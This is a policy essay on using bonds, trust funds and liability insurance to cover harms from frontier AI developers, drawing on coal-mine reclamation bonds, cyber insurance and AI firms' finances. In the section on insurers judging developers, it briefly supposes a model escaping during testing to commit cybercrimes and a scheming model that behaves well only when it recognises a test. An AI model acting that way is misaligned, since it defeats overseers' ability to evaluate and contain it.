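| III | Show that the plants survive for 5 years (10 in dry areas) and meet all remaining duties | The rest | $1 million |

Before each release, the company has to advertise its request in a local newspaper for four weeks. Neighbours can object and demand a public hearing.

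If the company doesn't restore the land, the agency takes the bond and spends it on the site, or lets the surety do the work. The company still owes any shortfall. GAO counted more than 450 forfeited bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money was enough in 52% of cases and too little in 22%, and officials didn't yet know about the rest. Bonds fell short in about three in ten of the cases with a known result, even though contractors can price this kind of work. Officials said some shortfalls arose because companies had departed from their mining plans or caused water pollution that the original estimate hadn't included.

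The agency can demand a larger bond when costs rise, but by then the company may be unable to pay. In 2014 Utah's regulator decided that one mine needed about $195,000 on top of its $445,000 bond. The operator had stopped mining there in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, and it never provided the extra money.

### Self-bonding and the coal bankruptcies

Under the federal rules, a company can self-bond if it has been in business for five years and has either a credit rating of A or better or sufficiently strong accounts. One way to pass the accounts test is to have a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, liabilities of no more than 2.5 times net worth, and current assets of at least 1.2 times current liabilities. A company's self-bonds can't exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. If the company stops qualifying, it has 90 days to provide another kind of bond.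 If it doesn't, it is supposed to stop mining and start restoring the land.

The three largest American coal companies, including Peabody Energy and Arch Coal, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016, according to WORC's *Now is the time to end self bonding*. GAO puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion.

In 2015, Wyoming decided that one mine operator no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. The company entered bankruptcy without doing so. Wyoming let it keep mining without a valid bond because the state thought the company was more likely to pay for restoration if it kept operating. In return, the state was promised $61 million ahead of other creditors if the company was liquidated. That was 15% of the original bond, and the state would have had to compete with other creditors for the remaining $350 million.

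The company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after Wyoming's order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement. By October 2017 all three companies had completed their reorganisation plans and had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. Nationally, self-bonds fell from $3.86 billion in mid-2016 to nearly $1 billion, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*. The states avoided a large loss because the companies survived. If the companies had closed, their self-bonds might have been worth little.

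GAO found several weaknesses in the financial tests. They rely on accounts of a company's past finances, a subsidiary can pass while its parent is in trouble, and a state may not know how much a company has self-bonded in other states. Even with better accounting, a regulator would be tempted to delay demanding a replacement bond from a struggling company, because the demand could push the company into bankruptcy.

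The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land, stopped accepting self-bonds for metal mines in 2001. It reasoned that any company sound enough to self-bond should have little trouble getting another kind of guarantee. GAO asked Congress to end the practice for coal too, but federal rules still allowed it as of July 2026.

### Bond pools and sureties

Six states had alternative bonding systems, such as bond pools, when GAO collected its data. In a typical pool, a company posts a bond based on its acreage, and the bond may be less than the cost of restoring the land. The company also pays the pool a fee on each ton of coal, and the pool helps restore any mine that a member abandons. Unlike the retrospective premiums in nuclear power, these fees build up a fund before any company fails.

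Suppose 50 coal companies each have a mine that would cost $10 million to restore, and each posts a $4 million bond. If a shared fund pays the remaining $6 million whenever a company fails, $30 million covers five failures. That may be plenty if companies fail one at a time for unrelated reasons, but a collapse in coal demand could bankrupt ten at once and also reduce what the fund collects from its fee on each ton.

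An industry slump could also ruin a surety that has guaranteed many mines, because the surety can't recover its payouts from bankrupt companies. Sureties backed $7.8 billion of the $10.2 billion in coal-mine guarantees that GAO counted in 2017. If one failed, every mine it backed would need a new bond within 90 days, when the remaining sureties would be least willing to sell one.

GAO doesn't report how many sureties share the business, so the size of this danger is unclear. The failures it describes were small. An insolvent surety had guaranteed $760,000 for four Alabama mines, and the state had collected only $127,000 by May 2017. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond. GAO rates the risk from surety bonds as low to moderate. But IEEFA, an energy-finance institute that favours moving away from fossil fuels, worries that sureties might not pay in a sharper downturn.

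### The hard-rock rule

Hard-rock mines produce metals such as gold and copper, along with minerals such as phosphate, and can leave toxic waste for the government to clean up. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which lets the EPA clean up such sites and bill those responsible. The law also required the EPA to make certain classes of facilities show that they could pay for cleanup, and to choose the first classes by 1983. The EPA chose hard-rock mining in 2009, after environmental groups sued, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019). The agency proposed a rule in January 2017 and abandoned it a year later.

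The EPA argued in *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA Section 108(b) for Classes of Facilities* (2018) that modern mining practices and existing state and federal rules had already reduced the risk. It expected to spend $15–15.5 million a year cleaning up after the mines in question, while the proposed rule would have cost the industry $111–171 million a year. This comparison counts only the government's savings and leaves out any pollution that mines would have prevented because they had to buy cover, although encouraging safer practices was one of the proposal's two aims.

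The financial industry had also objected that victims and the government could claim directly from whoever guaranteed a mine. The shipowners' clubs made a similar objection in 1994, but the Coast Guard went ahead and new guarantors appeared. The EPA treated the objection as another reason to drop its rule, so nobody learned whether guarantors would have come forward.

Six environmental groups challenged the decision and lost. Justia's summary of *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019) gives two main grounds. The court found the word "risk" in the statute ambiguous, so the EPA could read it as financial risk instead of danger to health and the environment. It also found that nothing in the statute required a rule for hard-rock mining in particular.

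An AI law that left the details to an agency could fail in the same way. The Superfund law requires the EPA to base the required amount on past payments by its clean-up fund, insurers and courts. There have been no such payments for AI catastrophes, so an agency following a similar instruction could conclude that no requirement was needed. Congress could prevent this by naming the companies covered and setting a minimum amount that applies until the agency sets another.

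### Wells on federal land

Oil and gas companies must post a bond with the Bureau of Land Management before they disturb the surface of a federal lease. The bond is meant to pay for plugging the wells and restoring the land. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 or more, but the bureau had gone decades without a major update to the minimum bonds before it raised them in 2024. The table shows how many wells each bond would pay to plug at $20,000 apiece.

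| What the bond covers | Minimum before 2024 | Wells it would plug | Minimum set in 2024 | Wells it would plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | 0 | $150,000 | 7 |
| All of a company's leases in a state | $25,000 | 1 | $500,000 | 25 |
| All of a company's leases nationwide | $150,000 | 7 | No longer allowed | – |

The earlier lease figure comes from E&E News' *Trump targets Biden’s oil well cleanup requirements*. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, cites the bureau's finding that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and provided $671 per well. That is about 3% of the cost of plugging even an inexpensive well.

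Companies with older bonds have not yet had to meet the new minimums. They originally had until June 2026 to increase their statewide bonds, but the Bureau of Land Management extended that deadline to June 22, 2027, the same deadline as for lease bonds (*BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*). In June 2026 the bureau proposed returning to the old minimums. It took comments until August 24 and also asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds.

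The Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) argues that high minimums tie up capital and discourage drilling, and the bureau can still demand larger bonds from risky companies when it reviews them. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, adds that small operators got little help from the surety market. Their difficulty is real, but a surety's reluctance may also be a sign that a company is unlikely to plug its wells. The bureau plans to review bonds every five years, but Utah's experience suggests that a company can fail before the regulator asks it for a larger bond. Texas avoided that delay by requiring bonds from every producer, and Boomhower found that departing firms abandoned far fewer wells afterward.

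### Costs that a bond can't fix in advance

Bonds suit work like reshaping a mine or plugging a well because the work is certain, happens in a known place and comes to an end. But polluted water can flow from a coal mine indefinitely. Regulators cannot approve a mine if they expect this, so the original bond doesn't include the cost of treating it. State mining officials told GAO that sureties prefer shorter jobs with a clear finish.

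Some states use trust funds instead. If treating the water costs $400,000 a year and a fund earns 4% after inflation, a deposit of $10 million can pay for treatment forever:

$400,000 / 0.04 = $10 million

West Virginia supports its fund with a tax on coal, while Pennsylvania lets individual companies set up their own.

A coal company's bond pays only to restore the mined land. The company must separately carry liability insurance of at least $300,000 per accident and $500,000 in total for harm to other people or their property, such as blasting damage to a neighbour's house. Congress and the regulators thus separated the predictable cost of restoration from the uncertain cost of accidents, and an AI law could do the same.

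### Which AI duties resemble restoration

When a developer closes, the duty most like restoring a mine is dealing with its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The table sorts this and other duties by whether a contractor could price them beforehand.

| Duty | Could a contractor price it? | Suitable source of money |
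|---|---|---|
| Deleting the weights or moving them to secure storage | Yes | Bond |
| Helping customers switch to another system | Mostly | Bond |
| Sending an emergency team after an incident | Yes, for a fixed team and period | Bond |
| Watching for misuse of a stolen or published model | The yearly cost, but not the end date | Trust fund |
| Compensating victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease | No | Liability insurance, as far as insurers will sell it |

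An emergency team of 200 specialists, at $3,000 each per day, would cost $54 million for 90 days. Adding the $100 million estimated earlier for an orderly closure would bring the bond to $154 million. At the 1–5% fee that Costanza and Cornwell give, a surety would charge $1.5–7.7 million, which a leading developer could easily afford. Most of the bond could be returned in stages as the developer deleted its weights and its customers moved elsewhere.

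An inspector can see whether a mining company has filled a pit, but can't be sure that nobody kept a copy of an AI model. The regulator should therefore hold back part of the developer's bond for several years, as coal agencies do until the plants on restored land have survived. It would also need access to the developer's computers and encryption keys so that a contractor could secure the model's weights. The developer should arrange that access before it trains the model, since the staff who could provide it may have left by the time the regulator needs it.

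Large developers would probably ask to self-bond. Under the coal rules, a developer with a tangible net worth of $100 billion could self-bond for up to $25 billion. But an AI disaster could create claims against the developer and destroy its value at the same time, and a regulator might hesitate to shut down a developer whose customers depended on it. There is little reason to take that risk for a $154 million bond, since a company this rich could deposit the cash.

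Such a bond would barely change the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because it amounts to about 0.015% of a $1 trillion loss. Its purpose is to pay for work that the developer could otherwise abandon. A bond for deleting the weights would also be useless once the developer had published them, so both the bond and a ban on publication would have to be in place before the model's release.

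## Whether insurers reduce the risks they cover

A bond can pay to secure a bankrupt developer's model weights, but victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would depend mostly on liability insurance for compensation. Lawmakers who make such insurance compulsory usually hope it will prevent some accidents as well as pay for them. Scholars have long disagreed about whether it does. Some see insurers as private regulators with better information than the government, while others think insurers at best undo part of the carelessness that insurance causes.

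### The case for insurers as regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers already do much of what safety regulators do, and sometimes do it better. Once an insurer has collected the premium, it keeps whatever it would have paid out on the claims it prevents. Competition gives it another reason to reduce risk. Suppose a factory's expected claims are $50,000 a year, and sprinklers costing $4,000 a year would cut them to $40,000. An insurer that requires sprinklers can charge $10,000 less, which leaves the factory $6,000 better off, and can win its business from a rival that doesn't require them.

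An insurer loses money when it misjudges a danger, whereas a government agency doesn't pay for the resulting accidents. Insurers can also offer factory owners a discount for installing sprinklers and let each owner decide, while a law might force every factory to install them, even where they cost more than they save.

The table gives examples of insurers' methods from the article and from a shorter version that the Cato Institute published.

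| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Pricing | Pollution insurers take up to 30% off the premium of firms that join private programmes with strict codes and on-site audits |
| Inspection and advice | Pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills and advise the owners |
| Conditions of cover | Property insurers sometimes demand more than the local building code does |
| Research | Home insurers fund a centre that tests building methods against simulated hurricanes |
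| Pressure on lawmakers | Insurers rate towns on their building codes, and a poor rating can raise residents' premiums |
| Claims handling | Insurers cancel a policy if they discover after a loss that the customer lied on the application |

Insurers may also pay for precautions that customers would neglect because other people get much of the benefit. A hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car also protects other cars by deterring thieves. The owner has too little reason to buy one, but a company that insures many cars gains from the wider effect. The Cato Institute's version reports that discounts of 20% are common. AI safety research has a similar problem, since a developer pays for the work and its rivals can use the results.

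Car safety ratings are one of the clearest cases of insurers reducing risk. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes the results, often using stricter standards than the government's. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that property insurers funded the development of standards and certification for electrical equipment when electricity was new. He also gives car insurers some credit for the 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but roads and medical care improved too, so it is unclear how much credit insurers deserve. A study of American drivers that he cites is more direct evidence. Those who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer under monitoring.

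### Why the critics are unconvinced

Two insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, call this favourable view the "regulation thesis" and think its supporters expect too much. Their main objection is that an insurer's effect should be measured against the harm a firm would do without insurance. Suppose an uninsured firm does $10 million of harm a year. Once insured, it grows careless and the harm rises to $15 million, until the insurer's inspections bring it down to $12 million. The inspections prevent $3 million of harm a year, but the firm still does $2 million more than it did without insurance.

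They make a similar point about deductibles, which they regard as an absence of insurance rather than a way for insurers to improve safety. Trout replies that a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size would suggest. More broadly, he argues that many firms are too careless before they buy any insurance, so an insurer may make them more careful than they would have been without it.

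A liability insurer also profits when its customers win lawsuits, whether or not they have become safer. Even Trout cites research finding that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims gave advice that focused on avoiding lawsuits and did little to promote fair treatment at work.

Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, go further, arguing that insurers as a group want risk to continue because they would have nothing to sell without it. They say insurers have tried to slow the arrival of self-driving cars, partly by lobbying for rules that make it harder to enter the industry. If so, an insurer might help each customer become safer while insurers as a group resist a technology that would remove the danger altogether. Trout notes that other scholars dispute the claim.

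### What cyber insurers did

The critics' main evidence about AI comes from cyber insurance, which pays for losses such as data theft and computer failures. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) starts with a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of personal information. People who learned that their data had been stolen began to sue. By 2015, according to a survey the article cites, legal costs averaged $1.07 million per breached firm, compared with $170,000 for notifying those affected. Insurers started to sell cover for these costs.

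In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could revise their terms every year, while a new regulation might take many years.

Instead, insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. A proper technical test would have caught the gap, but it would have cost more and needed specialists whom most insurers didn't employ. Brokers and clients also pressed for quick, unobtrusive checks, as Schwarcz and Wolff explain, and an insurer that insisted on more risked losing customers to its competitors. Most insurers therefore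 based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Competition improved safety in the sprinkler example because the insurer could easily see whether the factory had sprinklers, but when a precaution is hard to check, competition may favor the insurer that asks the fewest questions.

Insurers also failed to learn much from their own claims. They often supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation of a cyberattack, and some lawyers didn't want anyone to record which defences had been missing, because people suing the attacked company might obtain the report. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, rose far more than insurers had expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Congress had waited two decades for the private sector to collect data on cyberattacks, and in 2022 it passed a law requiring operators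 of critical infrastructure to report them.

This history is good evidence that premiums gave companies little reason to improve their security, but weaker evidence about whether insurance made security better or worse overall. Neither of Schwarcz and Wolff's two articles compares attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones, so their account can't separate the effect of insurance from that of attackers' growing skill.

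Trout thinks cyber insurers have started to solve the problem. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the cloud companies that host them, and insurers broadly agree on certain defences that customers must have.

Tech Policy Press partly credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard. But Schwarcz and Wolff argue that many insurers still depend on questionnaires and lack good evidence about which defences work best. Both accounts can be true, because an insurer that refuses to cover companies without multi-factor authentication raises the minimum standard even if it offers no reward for doing more.

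### When prevention outweighs moral hazard

Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. His framework comes down to a subtraction:

change in harm = harm added by moral hazard − harm prevented by the insurer

Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer prevents more harm than its cover adds. This can't happen if firms already take the right amount of care, because the insurer has nothing to correct. Trout therefore first looks for reasons firms might be too careless, then asks whether insurers are likely to address them.

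In frontier AI, he points to limited assets, optimism, the race for market share, and managers who may neglect a rare disaster because they expect to change jobs before it happens.

A firm's fear of closing can lead it to spend either more or less on safety. Trout discusses a 2017 model by Evans and Gilpatric in which bankruptcy costs the owners their future profits as well as their current assets. The firm may take more care than is worthwhile if an accident is the main threat to its survival, but it cuts safety spending to stay in business if the main threat is weak sales. Evans and Gilpatric prefer minimum asset requirements to insurance in this situation. Trout objects that a higher requirement would put more firms at risk of closure, since a firm that fell below it would have to stop operating. His objection is strongest for a start-up that can't raise more capital, because a firm whose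 owners put in new money would have a larger cushion against poor sales.

Four things then determine how much an insurer achieves:

- **The policyholder.** A few large companies that keep good records are easier to supervise than millions of consumers.
- **The risk.** If one accident could cost an insurer a great deal, it can't afford to wait for claims data and has to study the danger beforehand. Clear, strict liability helps too, because lawyers then have less room to argue the claim away.
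- **The insurer.** Specialists, and especially mutual insurers, have been good at limiting moral hazard. A captive insurer is too dependent on its owner to restrain it.
- **The market.** Competition sometimes makes insurers work harder, but an insurer with few rivals keeps more of the benefit from its safety research.

Trout uses case studies of cyber, pandemic, terrorism and nuclear insurance to test how well insurers can price extreme risks. Cyber insurers misjudged ransomware, but he notes that cyber insurance is profitable overall. Pricing by clients' revenue and industry was evidently accurate enough to keep total premiums above total claims. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that crude pricing can keep insurers solvent, but disagree with Trout about whether solvency improves safety.

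Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then quickly restricted their terrorism policies or left the market. Construction projects stalled because banks often wouldn't lend to uninsured builders, and the government had to intervene. Insurers have since developed models of terrorist attacks, and the federal terrorism insurance programme requires them to work through scenarios. For pandemics, insurers can use epidemiologists' models of how a disease spreads.

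Trout concludes that insurers can generally price a danger they have identified, even if they are very unsure of its probability, but struggle with dangers they haven't thought of. For instance, nuclear insurers' early estimate of how often serious incidents would occur was more accurate than the government's. Ransomware fits this conclusion less well, because insurers knew about it before 2019 but did not foresee the surge. Identifying a danger may not be enough to price it if the people behind it can change their methods.

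Trout completed this research with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative before he joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which he says didn't fund it. He had also argued for AI insurance while working as a consultant for AIUC, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist.

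### Whether an insurer could judge a frontier developer

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be even harder to assess than ordinary computer networks. Trout replies that an insurer can red-team a working model, or attack it to look for weaknesses, at little cost. Nobody can do that to a working nuclear reactor. But red-teaming a released model doesn't show how well the developer guards its weights or contains models it is still testing. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe is a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. To judge that risk, an insurer would need to inspect the developer's internal systems repeatedly as they changed.

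Trout also expects AI insurers to face fewer intelligent adversaries than cyber insurers do, provided AI systems aren't scheming against their creators. This exception is important because a model that recognised a test and behaved well only during the test would make a dangerous developer look safe.

Most insurers don't employ people who could do these inspections. They could hire them or work with specialist firms such as AIUC and Armilla AI, but their premiums might not cover the cost if many insurers shared the market. Suppose that five developers each pay a premium of $20 million a year, and that a good inspection team has 50 specialists costing $500,000 each. A single insurer covering all five would spend $25 million of its $100 million in premiums on the team. If each developer had a different insurer, and designing the tests took nearly as many people for one client as for five, each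 insurer would need to spend nearly $25 million, which is more than its $20 million premium, so it would probably send a questionnaire instead. This is why Trout favours one specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual.

However, researchers still disagree about which safeguards work, so even an expert insurer could verify that a developer had carried out every test it promised and still not know how much to take off the premium.

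### Whether losses would teach insurers enough

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may find it fairly easy to model crashes of self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent. But many other AI failures stay hidden. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim's insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Companies also have little reason to publicise their own mistakes.

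Trout considers the lack of data a poor objection, since every new risk starts without any and insurers can study the causes in advance. But an insurer that models a disaster before it happens cannot easily check whether the model is right. Insurers would see claims for bad advice or copied text more often, but would learn little from them about whether a developer could contain a dangerous AI model.

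The lack of data also helps optimistic insurers win business, because the insurer that most underestimates a risk will tend to offer the lowest price. Economists call this the winner's curse. Trout believes it also affects AI developers, because the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that takes the danger least seriously. He thinks established insurers have learned to protect themselves by charging more when they are uncertain, but the ransomware losses suggest this habit is unreliable in a fast-growing market.

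### Whether competition would lower standards

If developers can choose among insurers, they may choose the one with the least demanding inspections, as many cyber insurance customers did. Ben-Shahar and Logue would expect a stricter insurer to win them back with a lower premium. To do that, the insurer must know that its inspections reduce claims, and for rare disasters it might not find out for decades.

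A mutual covering every major developer would remove this temptation. Trout argues that no single member could control the mutual's board, and that each, like a reactor owner, would want the others to be careful. But the members would share some interests that the public doesn't. If they all wanted to release models faster, they could vote for lenient standards.

Trout argues, as Shavell did, that premiums tied to the scale of a company's activity would restrain that activity even if insurers never learned to tell careful developers from careless ones. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* describes the drawback of putting developers with different safety practices in the same price band. For example, if a careful developer has expected claims of $10 million a year and a careless one of the same size has $30 million, an insurer might charge each of them $20 million.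 Both might grow more slowly, but the careful developer would be subsidising its rival, a disadvantage it wouldn't have without the insurance.

### Lawyers, disclosure and direct regulation

Both sides worry that insurers would find it cheaper to defend lawsuits than to prevent accidents. Trout proposes strict liability for AI catastrophes so that a developer would gain less by hiding evidence of its negligence, though the developer could still dispute whether its model caused the harm. He also wants disclosure rules, and says breach-notification laws led cyber insurers to put more effort into reducing harm.

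Schwarcz and Wolff would rely mainly on the government to require incident reports, audits and tests. They concede that regulators would have many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to demand. Unlike an insurer, a regulator can insist on seeing a developer's records without worrying that the developer will take its business elsewhere, but it also won't lose money if it misreads them. The two sides largely agree on reporting, and both welcome California's 2025 law, S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards.

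## How much cover and capital frontier AI developers have

Insurers can supervise a developer only if they insure it, and by late 2026 they covered very little of the harm that frontier AI could do. OpenAI's cover for AI risks is reportedly limited to about $300 million. Anthropic held roughly $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the victims of a large accident would depend mainly on the developer's own money. How much they could collect depends on who else has a claim to that money.

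### Cover on sale

A few insurers sell policies for AI. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist policies at $25–50 million per customer. The $300 million figure for OpenAI's insurance cover comes from people who spoke to the Financial Times in October 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. That figure is second-hand and a year old. AI companies also carry ordinary business insurance, which might pay for some AI accidents.

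These sums are far below Trout's $20 billion because he estimated the most any one company could buy. Insurers had agreed to sell OpenAI about 1.5% of that amount.

Most of the people who describe this shortage earn their living from insurance. The table gives their views as Hindustan Times reports them, except for Aon's, which comes from *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral.

| Speaker | View | Commercial interest |
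|---|---|---|
| George Lewin-Smith, Testudo | The biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it | Testudo sells AI insurance |
| Nick Studer, Marsh | Insurers offer too little cover for every AI risk, though this is changing | Marsh is a broker and earns money by arranging cover |
| Kevin Kalinich, Aon | Insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but not thousands of linked losses | Aon is a broker and arranged OpenAI's cover |
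| Rune Kvist, AIUC | The developers' plans to sell shares are drawing attention to gaps in their insurance | AIUC sells AI insurance |

All four would gain if developers or governments became more worried about the gap. But OpenAI faces lawsuits that could cost it billions and has only about $300 million of cover, which supports Lewin-Smith's claim.

The linked losses that Kalinich describes help to explain the low limits. If a flaw in one model led 10,000 businesses to claim $1 million each on their policies, their insurers would owe $10 billion at once. An insurer that covered both a business and the developer would pay twice for the same flaw. The size of a claim is also hard to predict. The AI losses that CSIS lists range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

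Insurers often test an AI system before they cover it, so a developer can show even a small policy to investors and regulators as evidence that an outsider has examined the risk.

### What insurers exclude

General insurers are preparing to exclude AI from the policies that most businesses already have. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to aicentral, the broader form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury as well as for harms such as defamation in advertising, while the narrower form, CG 40 48, keeps cover for physical harm.

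By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The law firm Hunton wrote the article to advise policyholders, who may need lawyers when insurers refuse to pay. Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, for example, says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and told regulators it had no plans to apply the exclusions.

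Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks currently fall under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. If insurers start using AI exclusions, a business that harms someone with an AI tool may have no insurance to pay the claim. The victim would then have more reason to pursue the developer.

Dedicated AI policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a model named in the policy and used for its stated purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. The first term could defeat a frontier developer's claim if the model that caused the harm was still in testing, and the second could defeat it because nobody can fully explain how these models reach their answers. Cyber policies usually exclude physical injury, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report. If an AI-assisted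 attack shut down a hospital's computers, such a policy might pay to restore the data but not to compensate injured patients. If a law required insurance without specifying what it must cover, developers could comply by buying policies like these.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement, the document an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also warned that it might be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all, according to the National Law Review.

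Companies list many risks in IPO filings, partly because investors may sue over a danger they failed to mention. Anthropic's statement is therefore a legal precaution and doesn't rest on any published estimate of the possible damage. The copyright settlement is firmer evidence of a shortfall. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't pay the whole $1.5 billion and that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses.

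Developers limit most of their liability to customers by contract. Under OpenAI's standard business terms, a customer can recover no more than it paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. A business that paid $100,000 and lost $10 million through a model's error could recover at most 1% of its loss. Copyright claims are an exception, because the main developers promise to protect customers against them. These limits don't bind people who have no contract with the developer, so the developer's largest potential liabilities are to them.

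### Captives and self-insurance

Because so little cover is available, OpenAI and Anthropic have considered paying claims out of investors' money. CSIS reports that both have looked into captive insurers, which Microsoft, Meta and Google have used for some of their cyber and online-platform risks since the 2010s.

Money that a developer moves into a captive insurer is much like reserved capital. It may be safer there if the captive can't lend it back, but the total available to victims doesn't increase unless the captive buys reinsurance from outside companies. A regulator therefore shouldn't mistake a captive's policy for outside insurance.

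### Market value, revenue and cash

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so outsiders can now compare its market value with the money it has. The market value and public offering proceeds below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the other figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

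| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market value on the first day of trading | About $2 trillion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, September 30 | $131.8 billion |
| Anthropic's expected proceeds from the public offering | $79.4 billion |
| Private share sale to six technology companies | $26 billion |

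The last three rows add up to about $237 billion, before subtracting anything Anthropic has spent since September. Revenue adds little to this for now, because the business cost slightly more to run than it brought in.

The $2 trillion valuation reflects the profits investors expect Anthropic to make, and a disaster could destroy most of it. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, and an accident drives away so many customers that the business is worth only $300 billion before it pays any damages. If a court awarded victims $100 billion, the developer could pay from its cash or by selling new shares. If the court awarded $1 trillion, the victims could recover at most $300 billion, even by taking over the company.

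The owners in this example lose $1.2 trillion even before paying damages, which gives them a strong reason to prevent the accident. Market value is therefore a better guide to deterrence than to compensation. But the owners would lose nothing more from harm beyond $300 billion, and they would have less reason to prevent an accident that nobody could trace to their model.

### Where victims rank in a bankruptcy

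If a developer went bankrupt in the United States, the law would generally distribute its money in this order:

1. Secured lenders collect from the property that the company pledged to them.
2. Lawyers and others who run the bankruptcy receive their fees, followed by certain unpaid wages and taxes.
3. Accident victims, suppliers and ordinary bondholders share what is left in proportion to what each is owed.
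4. Shareholders receive anything that remains.

Victims have no priority for payment over a company that sold the developer computing power. This matters a great deal for Anthropic, which has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of this within 12 months.

Anthropic can end some of these contracts early. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that from 2027 it can end a deal with SpaceX by giving 90 days' notice. Other contracts bind it whether or not it uses the computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites contracts of this kind worth $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft.

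While customers keep buying, a developer can pay its suppliers out of revenue. The danger to victims comes from a disaster that also closes the business, for example because governments ban its models. A bankrupt company can abandon contracts it no longer needs, but the suppliers can claim for their losses. The table assumes a developer with $200 billion of unpledged assets and suppliers who claim either nothing or $250 billion.

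| Victims' claims | Suppliers' claims | Paid per dollar owed | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | None | $1.00 | $100 billion |
| $100 billion | $250 billion | $0.57 | $57 billion |
| $1 trillion | None | $0.20 | $200 billion |
| $1 trillion | $250 billion | $0.16 | $160 billion |

If the developer had also pledged $50 billion of its assets to secured lenders, the $57 billion in the second row would fall to $43 billion. The suppliers would have smaller claims if they could rent the computing to someone else, but they might find few customers after a disaster that led to restrictions on the whole industry.

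Suppliers may also be paid much sooner than victims. If Anthropic had no revenue, its $237 billion would cover payments to suppliers of $69.8 billion a year for a little over three years. By comparison, the last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident. A bankruptcy filing would stop most payments to suppliers, but managers who hoped to save the company might delay filing until much of the cash was gone.

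Some of the hardware a developer uses belongs to other companies, so victims can't seize it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt.

Long computing contracts discourage a developer from pausing even when its own safety researchers recommend it, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams that calls for public licensing of frontier AI. The $69.8 billion due within a year is about $190 million a day. During a pause, the developer would still pay for much of that computing without earning anything from it.

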